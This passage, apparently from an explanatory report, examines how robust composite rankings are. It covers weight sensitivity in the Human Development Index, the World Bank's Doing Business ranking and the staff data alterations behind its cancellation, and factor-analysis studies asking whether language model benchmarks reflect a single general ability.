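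The 2004 index covered 177 countries, which makes 15,576 pairs. Foster and colleagues found that 10,875 of them, just under 70%, were fully robust, and about 92% survived a shift of a quarter of the weight. Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 pairs were fully robust. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012), a revised version of the study, reports that 20 of the 45 survived the quarter shift. Norway, in first place, would have tied with Iceland after a shift of 20%. The range restriction described earlier explains why the order is less robust among the top places, which are the ones newspapers mainly report.

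The ranking at the top of the HDI would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on the weights. In 2004, the top ten countries scored between 0.947 and 0.965. Ravallion cites a study by Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer that used later corrections to the data to estimate the error in each country's score. The standard deviation of the error was 0.03 for the United States, which is larger than the gap between first and tenth place, and 0.11 for Niger. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, whom Ravallion also cites, found that no country had more than a 75% chance of truly belonging in the top ten, and suggested publishing a few groups of countries instead of exact ranks.

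Studies that altered more than the weights found a less stable ranking. According to Seth and McGillivray, Cherchye and colleagues let the rescaling, the type of mean and the weights vary together, and nearly 75% of the pairs of countries in the 2002 index could then change order. Cahill had earlier tried six alternative sets of weights and found rankings statistically indistinguishable from the official one. These results are compatible because Cahill compared whole rankings under a few sets of weights, while Cherchye and colleagues looked for any allowed combination that would reverse a pair.

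### Why other indices did worse

Foster and colleagues also tested the Index of Economic Freedom, from the Heritage Foundation and the Wall Street Journal, and the Environmental Performance Index, which researchers at Yale and Columbia helped to develop. The environmental index has versions with two, six and ten components, which divide the same data more and more finely. The last column below shows the share of pairs that would be fully robust if the components were unrelated, which is 1 / 2^(k − 1) for k components.

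| Index | Components | Fully robust pairs | If components were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 25% |
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

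All three versions of the environmental index give every country the same score at the official weights, but the share of robust pairs falls from almost half to almost none as the breakdown gets finer. Foster and colleagues show that the number of components alone has no effect. Listing one component three times and splitting its weight among the copies leaves every result unchanged, because the copies all rank countries the same way. Robustness falls when the new components rank countries differently, because each one is another measure on which the lower-ranked country might score higher.

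When an index has two components, the fully robust share can be calculated exactly from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The fully robust share is (tau + 1) / 2. For the two halves of the environmental index, environmental health and ecosystem vitality, tau was −0.053, so countries' ranks on the two halves were almost uncorrelated and the fully robust share was 47.4%, as shown in the table.

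For more than two components, the formula gives only an upper limit, calculated from the pair that agrees least. In the 2004 HDI, tau was 0.66 between health and income, 0.58 between income and education, and 0.55 between health and education. The lowest value gives a limit of 78%, not far above the actual 70%. In the Index of Economic Freedom, the lowest tau was −0.34, so countries that scored higher on one of its ten kinds of freedom tended to score lower on another. When components conflict like this, no averaging method can produce a ranking that everyone must accept.

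Full robustness is a very strict standard for an index with ten components, since a leader fails if it is even slightly behind on one of them. Seth and McGillivray object that the test includes weightings that put all the weight on one component, which nobody who wanted a composite would choose. They prefer to agree on minimum and maximum acceptable weights for each component and test only the weightings within those limits.

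### Improvement over time

Seth and McGillivray used this narrower test to compare each country with its own past. They let health and education each count for between 10% and 70% of the total and income for between 5% and 80%. Only the five extreme combinations of weights need checking, because a country's change in score is a weighted sum of its changes on the three components. If the change is positive at all five, it is positive at every weighting in these ranges. For the geometric version, they took logarithms first to turn the product into a sum.

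In Seth and McGillivray's published tables, all 123 countries in the sample had a higher HDI in 2013 than in 1980, and the improvement was robust to changes in the weights for 110 of them on the arithmetic mean and 111 on the geometric mean. The abstract of their 2016 working paper, *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, reported that more than two-thirds of country improvements over this period were not robust, but the tables don't show that most of the progress recorded by the HDI depended on the weights.

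The two-thirds figure comes from a much harder test, in which Seth and McGillivray split the 33 years into six periods and counted the countries whose index rose robustly in every one. Only 33 of the 123 countries passed with the arithmetic mean and 36 with the geometric mean, so more than two-thirds failed in at least one period. Most of those failed in only one or two. The published counts for the arithmetic mean add up to 678 rises over the six periods, of which 569 (84%) were robust.

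The failures were most common in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1985, the arithmetic index rose in 111 countries, but only 78 of the rises were robust. Health and education improved almost everywhere, while income fell in 54 of the 123 countries, so whether a country had progressed overall often depended on the weight given to income. Over three decades, the gains in health and schooling were large enough that this weight mattered much less. The HDI is therefore much more reliable for showing progress over a generation than over five years.

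### When small differences decide something

Ravallion describes a case in which small differences between scores affect how a lot of money is distributed. The World Bank scores the policies of poor countries and uses the scores to allocate cheap loans. The version used for loans puts about two-thirds of the weight on the quality of government, while a second version weights four areas of policy equally. The two versions have a correlation of 0.96, which many index designers would accept as proof that the weights hardly matter.

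The loan formula, however, is very sensitive to the score. A country's allocation per person rises by about 5% for each 1% increase in its score, so a score 4% higher brings about 22% more money. When Ravallion recalculated the allocations for 77 countries, moving from equal weights to the official ones raised the allocation by at least 20% for 16 countries and cut it by at least 20% for 15. Under a formula with broad bands or a gentler slope, the same disagreement over weights would have changed allocations much less.

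### The redundancy problem

The correlations that make the HDI's ranking robust also raise the question of whether the index is needed. Mark McGillivray, later a co-author of the robustness test, asked in the title of a 1991 paper whether the HDI was "yet another redundant composite development indicator." He found that the index ranked countries in much the same order as its components did, so a reader could use just one of them. Kovacevic (2010), in *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements*, lists the high correlation among the components as one of the main complaints about the index in its first 20 years.

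In the 2004 figures, the tau of 0.66 between income and health means that ranking countries by income alone puts 83% of pairs in the right order for health. If the three components are roughly jointly normal and equally correlated, at the average of their actual correlations, any one of them orders about 88% of pairs the same way as the whole index. Adding the other two then changes the order of only about one pair in eight.

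Foster and colleagues noticed a conflict between the two literatures. McGillivray's early paper treats a high correlation between the index and its components as a fault, but an index with a high correlation does better on the robustness test. They suggested that there might be an ideal compromise and left the question to later research.

The conflict is hard to avoid because it follows from the definition of full robustness. If a pair's order is fully robust, all the components agree on it, and the index only repeats the order that each of them already gives. The index can contradict income, or any other single component, only on the remaining 30% of pairs, where the order always depends on the weights. When the HDI ranks a poorer country above a richer one, that order therefore depends on how much the UNDP decided health and education should count. Many people would agree with that decision,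 but it is a judgment about what matters, which the data do not establish.

Components that rank countries similarly are also not interchangeable for other purposes. Ravallion recalls that Sri Lanka had outstanding life expectancy and literacy for its low income. A country like that matters more to someone studying health policy than the thousands of pairs of countries that all the measures rank in the same order, and it is easiest to spot from its separate component scores.

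### The HDI as a way of getting attention

Haq designed the index to stop people equating development with income, not to settle close comparisons. Even the critics give him some credit on this point. Klugman and colleagues attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity and to its message that development is about much more than economic growth. Ravallion thinks that it made many people more aware of parts of welfare that money doesn't measure well, and that it can be a useful corrective when a policy debate neglects public services. Sen changed his mind about the index. In the same 1999 essay, he wrote that Haq had been right, because the crude number drew readers into the detailed tables behind it.

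Alkire's *Measures of Human Development* attributes the same motive to the publishers of many international indices, who want to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage improvement. A ranking does this better than a table of separate indicators. The New York Times reported in 2006 that Norway had topped the Human Development Index for the sixth year in a row, but it would hardly have reported a small rise in school enrolment.

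Whether the attention changes policy is much less certain. The economist T. N. Srinivasan wrote in 1994 that he saw no evidence that it did. Sri Lanka's record had been well known long before 1990, he argued, and other countries had not copied it. He also thought that economists and policymakers had never treated income as the only measure of development, so there was no such view for the index to correct. In 2010, Ravallion saw more learning between countries than Srinivasan had, but he doubted that the HDI caused much of it. Governments tend to copy particular programmes, such as Mexico's cash payments to poor families, and a simple measure like infant mortality may put more pressure on them than a composite in which good results elsewhere can hide a failure. A prominent ranking also gives governments a reason to improve their position without improving much else, as happened with the World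 Bank's Doing Business ranking.

The HDI is still the best-known alternative to GDP and still uses the geometric mean. The UNDP has since changed the bounds, which weakens Ravallion's most striking example, a year of life valued at 51 cents in a country whose income was almost at the bottom of the scale. The scale now runs from $100 to $75,000 for income and from 20 to 85 years for life expectancy. In a country with an average income of $700 and a life expectancy of 57, both well above the minimums, the index values a year of life at about $37, or 5% of income. In a country with an income of $70,000 and a life expectancy of 82, the figure is about $7,400, or 11%. The index still puts a lower value on life in poor countries, even as a share of their income.

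The UNDP now publishes several companion indices, including one that lowers a country's score for inequality and another that lowers it for carbon emissions and heavy use of materials. The top scores in the main ranking are still as close as they were in 2004. In the 2025 report, which covered 193 countries, Iceland came first with 0.972, and Norway and Switzerland tied for second with 0.970.

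## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries on their rules for running a company. Governments can change these rules much faster than they can raise life expectancy or schooling, which count toward the Human Development Index and take years to improve. Many governments rewrote their rules to improve their rank. Meanwhile, the Bank kept changing how it measured the rules, and some of its staff altered figures under pressure from managers. The Bank ended the report in 2021.

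### From forms and fees to one rank

The last edition of *Doing Business*, for 2020, ranked 190 countries. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, counts 41 indicators in ten topics, including starting a business, getting electricity, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. Many are simple figures, such as the number of steps and days and the fees needed to register a company. The Bank collected the data from thousands of local experts.

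The Bank originally ranked countries on each topic and averaged the ten ranks. Ravallion objected that this hid the weight of every underlying item. For example, cutting a week from the time it takes to register a company might move one country up twenty places and leave another where it was.

Later editions scored each topic from 0 for the worst practice to 100 for the best, and the overall score was the plain average of the ten topic scores. *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, an audit by Morck and Shou (2018) of the University of Alberta, contains figures that fit this rule. In the 2015 edition, new methods changed the average country's score by −11.9 points on credit, −1.3 on protecting investors and +4.2 on insolvency. These changes add up to −9.0, and the average overall score fell by a tenth of that, 0.9.

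The Bank compared its ranking with rankings that weighted the topics in two other ways, and Ravallion reports correlations of 0.997 and 0.982. By the formula for reversed pairs, about 2% and 6% of pairs changed order. One country still fell from about 50th to 80th. A 2008 evaluation also found 2,200 corrections to the figures posted the year before, which moved 48 countries by ten places or more. The Bank ranked Georgia 18th, but Høyland, Moene and Willumsen put its true rank between 11th and 59th with 95% confidence.

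### Reforms aimed at the ranking

The Bank wanted the ranking to put pressure on governments, and it argued on its website that a single rank does this because politicians and journalists understand it easily. Morck and Shou quote a report in The Hindu that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had ordered faster reforms to improve the country's rank. In 2018 Rwanda announced reforms to construction permits, electricity connections and customs that were explicitly meant to raise its standing, and Quartz reported that Nigeria had made a better rank official policy. The evidence of influence on governments is much stronger for this ranking than for the HDI, but it consists of examples, and Ravallion thought it would be difficult to establish that the ranking caused the reforms.

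It is even less clear whether businesses benefited. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to raise their country's low rank quickly. The minister focused on the key indicators, changed a few laws and raised the rank markedly, but admitted that this was unlikely to help the country's development much. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, whom Ravallion cites, found almost no correlation in Africa between the official rules and what firms said happened to them. Sandefur and Wadhwa reported in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that a better score didn't reliably predict that businesses would report better conditions in the Bank's own surveys. They also objected that the index counted the costs of regulation and none of its benefits, so any tax or safety rule could only lower a country's score.

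The benefit to researchers is clearer. Morck and Shou found over 13,000 articles that mention both the World Bank and the ranking, including more than a hundred that use the data and appeared in prominent journals. Much of this benefit doesn't depend on an overall rank. Ravallion argues that studies of topics such as corruption or productivity should use the separate indicators and let the results determine how much each one matters.

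### Chile's fall

In January 2018, Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal that the political motives of Bank staff might have tainted the ranking, and he apologised to Chile. Chile ranked 34th in the 2014 edition, then 41st, 48th, 57th and 55th, according to Scroll.in's *Amid charges of political bias, World Bank to review Chile’s Ease of*. The socialist Michelle Bachelet was president for most of this period. When Romer recalculated the ranking in *Doing Business* using only items available in all five editions, Chile fell by 5 places instead of 21.

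Augusto López-Claros, who had run the indicators, called the charge of targeting Chile "wholly without merit". In his reply, printed in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he accepted that new methods explained some of the fall but said that other countries had also reformed more. Over four editions, Chile had made two reforms, Colombia six and Mexico eight. He also argued that the Bank was unlikely to sabotage Chile's rank while it was negotiating with Bachelet's government to open a research centre in Santiago. Within days, Romer withdrew the suggestion of political bias, writing in *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report* that he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers. He resigned later that month.

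Morck and Shou then checked the 2015 to 2017 editions for Chile and twelve other countries, tracing the published scores back to the questionnaires. They found no manipulation, and Bank staff gave them a reasonable justification for every change of method. Of the eleven changes that affected these editions, eight lowered Chile's score on the affected topic and two raised it. The largest drop was on credit, from 68.8 to 50, and the largest rise was on insolvency, from 31.5 to 47. Together, the changes lowered Chile's overall score by about 2.7 points and the average country's by about 2.3.

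A relative loss of only 0.4 points could help explain why Chile's published fall was 16 places larger than the fall in Romer's version, because a country's rank depends on the countries with similar scores. Chile would have dropped a long way if the countries just below it had lost less than the world average. Romer's version also left out everything the Bank had added since 2014, so the two rankings measured somewhat different things.

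Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy unlikely but criticised how the Bank chose its methods, because the team could see how a new method would change the ranking before adopting it. If an innocent change had put Chile first, they argued, the team would surely have checked it again. A method that produces plausible-looking results is less likely to be rechecked, so the results can influence the choice of method even when nobody intends to favour or harm a country.

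Shanta Devarajan, the Bank's senior director for development economics, replied in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018). He said that the Bank had consulted widely on the changes, which followed an outside panel's 2013 advice to broaden the indicators. He also said that the Bank discouraged comparing ranks across a change of method. According to Sandefur and Wadhwa, the same panel had also recommended dropping the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it. The Bank also invited comparisons over time by announcing in a press release that India had jumped in the ranking.

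India rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition. The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018) recalculated the ranking after rescaling the new scores to match the old ones. In the year the credit method changed, for example, India scored 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one, so Sandefur and Wadhwa multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. With the adjusted scores, India rose only five places.

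They attributed the difference to new methods and to countries joining the ranking, but neither convincingly explains it for that year. The Bank made no major changes to its method between the 2017 and 2018 editions, and Devarajan pointed out that it had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which came last. The recalculation does show that two consistent methods can differ by 25 places on how far one country moved in a single year.

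### The altered figures

By the time Romer spoke to the newspaper, Bank staff had altered another country's data. In 2020 the Bank admitted irregularities in two editions, and it published corrections that December. The ranks below come from Udayavani, and the effects on the list of most improved countries come from Taipei Times (2020).

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effect of the alteration |
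|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 | Hid a fall of seven places |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 | Made it the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 | Raised its score slightly |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 | Removed it from the ten most improved |

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member countries in 2017, while Chinese officials complained repeatedly about China's rank. When the draft put China 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. The team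 next considered using only the higher-scoring of the two cities surveyed in each large country, but that would have raised China's competitors too.

A change to the rules would have applied to every country, and the team changed China's data instead. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, worked with its managers to find figures they could defend changing. They chose three, on starting a business, credit and taxes. One concerned a law unique to China, so scoring it more generously wouldn't affect any other country. The three changes added nearly a point to China's overall score and moved the country up seven places, back to its rank of the year before.

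In the 2020 edition, the draft list of most improved countries had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. The investigators found that Djankov, by then a senior manager at the Bank, told the team to get Jordan out of first place. After a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects the report measured, so a high place made the Bank's advice look effective. Djankov also had three of Azerbaijan's reforms excluded. The Lokmat Times reports that Azerbaijan's published score was 76.7 and its corrected score was 78.5.

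The people accused disputed much of this. Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. She also denied to the investigators that she had asked Djankov to get involved. Djankov said he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition and didn't remember an email in which he approved the changes. The investigators did not believe his account of 2017, which conflicted with emails, building access records and other witnesses. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan, saying he distrusted its government's claims. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change.

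The internal audit also indicates that the problem went beyond a few senior people. Of 15 team members interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had manipulated it. Many had kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

### What a test of the weights could have caught

Pressure on the ranking corrupted it in three ways: governments improved the measured items without improving much else, the Bank changed its methods, and Bank staff altered the data. The robustness test that Foster and colleagues applied to the HDI would have helped only with the changes of method.

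That test shifts the weights but takes the component scores as given, so false data can pass it. Suppose China and another country had tied on all ten topics before the alterations. Afterwards, China would have led on three topics and trailed on none, and its lead would have counted as fully robust under the test. A minister who changes laws without changing practice can get the same result, as can an AI developer who trains a model specifically for a leaderboard's tests. Detecting this requires outside evidence, such as surveys of what firms experience.

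A weight test can detect a change of method if someone runs it on the old and new items together and starts the new ones at a weight of zero. The Bank had the data to do this, because it calculated scores under both methods for the year before each change. The test could have shown that Chile's position depended heavily on the new items, but not whether anyone had added them to hurt Chile.

Motive can be hard to judge even with good records. In 2019 Djankov brought forward a new way of scoring investor protection after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Bank managers later said that the method was technically sound and that the team had applied it equally to every country. Djankov told the investigators that it made the report more accurate, but admitted that he might have been wrong to introduce it without first informing member countries.

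Ordinary record-keeping would have been more useful against altered data. The internal auditors examined 112 changes made to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after the drafts had circulated within the Bank. Nine had no adequate explanation on file, and those were the nine irregularities staff reported in June 2020. Morck and Shou's audit covered none of these editions. In June 2018, eight months after the changes to China's data, they judged that the Bank's reviews made manipulating a single country's figures "exceedingly improbable".

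Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank commission regular outside audits, publish the underlying data and keep the ranks within the team until the report was final. The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business instead, and later replaced it with Business Ready (B-READY). Dropping the overall rank, as the 2013 panel had advised, would have removed the number that Chinese officials complained about, but governments could still have targeted individual indicators, as Ravallion's minister had done to raise his country's rank.

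## Studies looking for one general ability in language models

Researchers have seriously considered whether most language model benchmarks measure a single ability. If they did, a composite score would estimate that ability, and the choice of benchmarks would hardly matter. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers studying language models have borrowed the psychologists' methods. They agree that scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, but they disagree about how many abilities are involved and why the scores are linked.

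### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Suppose that a large number of models take four tests, and their scores correlate like this.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Python | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Java | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. The analyst first rescales each test to a variance of 1, so the four have a total variance of 4, and requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Here the best weights are 0.5 on every test. The resulting sum, called the first component, has a variance of 3 and so explains 75% of the total. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. It has positive weights on the mathematics tests and negative weights on the programming tests, so a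 model scores high on it by being better at mathematics than at programming. It explains 15% of the variance, and the last two components explain 5% each.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about how scores arise:

score = loading × factor + part specific to the test

A factor is an unobserved quantity that several tests share, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on that factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. One factor can't reproduce the table's correlations exactly, because tests of the same subject correlate more than tests of different subjects. In the closest fit, the loadings are about 0.82 and the factor explains 67% of the variance. Adding one factor for mathematics and one for programming makes the fit exact, and the general factor, which all the tests share, then explains 60% of the variance.

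The same table yields a general dimension that explains 75%, 67% or 60% of the variance, depending on the method. Component analysis gives the highest figure because it treats all variance as shared. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that it therefore does not separate out errors specific to one test, such as those caused by confusing instructions, and these end up in the estimates of ability.

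Even when the first component explains a high percentage of the variance in scores, it ranks many pairs of models differently from the individual tests. If the tests contribute equally, the component's correlation with each test is the square root of the share of variance it explains. A component that explains 75% of the variance has a correlation of 0.87 with each test. By the formula for reversed pairs, the component and the test then rank one pair of models in six in opposite orders. If the component explains half the variance, one pair in four is reversed.

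Some of the percentage can also be due to chance. The first component of four unrelated tests always explains at least 25% of the variance, and in a small sample it explains much more because some tests correlate by chance. Researchers therefore compare their components with those from random data of the same size, a method called parallel analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this by shuffling the scores of seven models on five tests. In 5% of the shuffles, the first component explained 58% or more of the variance.

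### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29 models released between 2020 and January 2023 performed on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic" and extracted three factors that explained most of the variance: comprehension (33%), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%).

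The three factors don't rule out a general ability. The method allowed them to correlate, and they did, at between 0.22 and 0.51. All three also correlated with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few language models, and a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

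Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public repository and cut the list to 591, mostly by removing near-copies. Their 12 tests were meant to cover four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. According to Kearns, the four abilities didn't fit the data, but a general factor plus a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests did. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% it usually explains in people.

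Ruan and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to predict how well models would perform. As Kearns describes their work, they reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They then used the components to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, which worked better than predicting from model size or training computation.

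### Newer and larger data sets

Epoch AI calculated the median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks that was used earlier to calculate reversed pairs. It sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within these categories and 0.68 between them. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities, two mathematics benchmarks should agree much more closely with each other than with a coding benchmark. The gap is small, which suggests that most of the agreement has little to do with subject. But Epoch included benchmark pairs with as few as five models in common. With that few models, two unrelated tests produce a rank correlation of at least 0.7 by chance about 12% of the time.

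Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind its index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second, which was borderline in the parallel analysis, had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The same contrast appeared in 2026, when Fable 5.1 led Epoch's software engineering scores and GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics.

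*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a cleaner single factor in Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In a one-factor model with similar loadings, the share of variance explained roughly equals the average correlation between benchmarks, so this result is close to Epoch's median correlation of 0.73.

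Two other studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles range from sarcasm to logic. The rank correlation between pairs of parts averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis supported five factors, one of which explained 72% of the variance that the parts shared.

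Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus one for each benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order that had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the order by leaderboard average and differed from it on about 17% of pairs. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. The estimates of the general factor also draw on each model's size and type of training, which probably moved down some small models with unusually high scores. Even so, range restriction predicts this pattern of a fairly stable order overall and a very unstable one at the top.

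Krakauer's data set is much smaller but covers a longer period, with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

### Why the studies find different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 65.6%, and one smaller factor |
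| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component, about 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component, about 50%; borderline second |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, one with 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor and one factor per benchmark |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 | First component, 90% |

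A study can only find a factor if several of its tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of next-word prediction and similar basic language skills, which formed a separate factor. Benchmarks for current models seldom include such tests, so that factor is absent from later results, whether or not models still differ in that ability. Epoch's set includes video, games and computer use, which helps explain why its first component is the weakest in the table.

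Missing scores can also affect the results. Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks is 42% full, and each added benchmark shrinks the set of models that have every score. The first component explained 93% of the variance with four benchmarks and 22 models, 90% with five benchmarks and 19 models, and about 62% with six benchmarks and nine models. Either the added benchmark or the loss of models could have caused the last drop. Epoch kept models with missing scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models. This preserves data but may exaggerate how much variance the first component explains, because the method makes the filled-in scores consistent with the rest.

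Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide far less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models and got very similar results, so the copies had little effect on their findings. But several studies in the table use versions of the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm one another.

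The number of large factors can depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns wanted to show that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. He added size to the analysis and also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of their range, where a small gain is harder to achieve. The dominant factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But with stretched scores and no size term, the split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have caused the split, and adding size made little further difference.

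### Size and release date

Tests can correlate just because newer models do better on all of them, as in the earlier example of two generations of models. Model size can have the same effect, since larger models also tend to score higher on all tests.

Krakauer's figures show how large the effect can be. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If date explains 60% of two tests, their correlation is

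r = 0.6 + 0.4 × (correlation after removing date)

Two tests that shared only a trend over time would therefore correlate at 0.6. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from all five benchmarks, the average correlation was still 0.71 and the first component explained 77% of the variance. Putting 0.71 into the formula gives 0.88, which is also the average correlation implied by a first component that explains 90% of the variance. The trend considerably inflates the agreement between benchmarks, but most of that agreement remains without the trend.

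Model size has a similar effect. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average rank correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose steadily with size, while the benchmark-specific factors hardly rose, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge.

It isn't clear that researchers should remove the effect of size. Kearns regards a factor that follows size as a failure to measure ability. But larger models may be more capable across the board because they are larger, and then removing the effect of size removes part of what the factor was supposed to measure. Whether to remove it depends on the comparison. Someone tracking progress over several years wants to count the improvement that comes with newer and larger models, but knowing that two models released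 the same month are both better than GPT-2 doesn't help someone choose between them.

### Models from the same period

Krakauer also compared models only with others released in the same period. Among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven released from April to September 2024, it explained 77%. Both figures are above the 58% that random data can reach. After September 2024, only four models had scores on even four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 64% of the variance among them, but four models are too few for any test.

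Krakauer concludes that the general factor was strongest while companies were all enlarging similar models, and weakened once they began to specialise. The decline from 92% to 77% would matter for rankings because it implies that the average correlation between two benchmarks fell from about 0.90 to 0.71, and that the share of pairs of models they order differently rose from 14% to 25%.

But seven models per period is very few, and the decline could have causes other than specialisation. The earlier period was twice as long and included the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores, so its models probably differed more in strength, which raises correlations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. On the easier benchmarks, strong models were getting too close to the maximum score to differ much, which lowers correlations.

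There is better evidence that benchmarks still agree within a period than that they agree less than before. The figure for 2024 models alone, 77%, matches the figure for all models with the time trend removed, and both imply a typical correlation of about 0.7. Neither figure applies directly to the few strongest models at a given time, which are more alike than the models in either sample.

### One ability or many

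Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once and the scores still rise together.

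AI systems can have narrow or broad abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text outperformed specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks.

Psychologists have a third explanation, which Krakauer traces to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. If each test draws on a random three-quarters of a large pool of small, independent skills, any two tests share enough skills to correlate at 0.75, and factor analysis finds one factor explaining 75% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues got that result for 156 models, so their finding is compatible with either one general ability or thousands of independent skills.

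Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the general factor in language models is intelligence or achievement. They use a definition of artificial intelligence that requires a system to complete novel tasks. A model that does well because its training covered similar material has shown achievement, like a student who has studied every past paper. Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, but they leave the question open in their abstract and use the neutral term "artificial general ability". Their distinction only partly overlaps with Epoch's. In the contingent world, high scores are mostly achievement, but a model could also have one broad body of learned knowledge that helps on every test, and this would be both a general ability and achievement.

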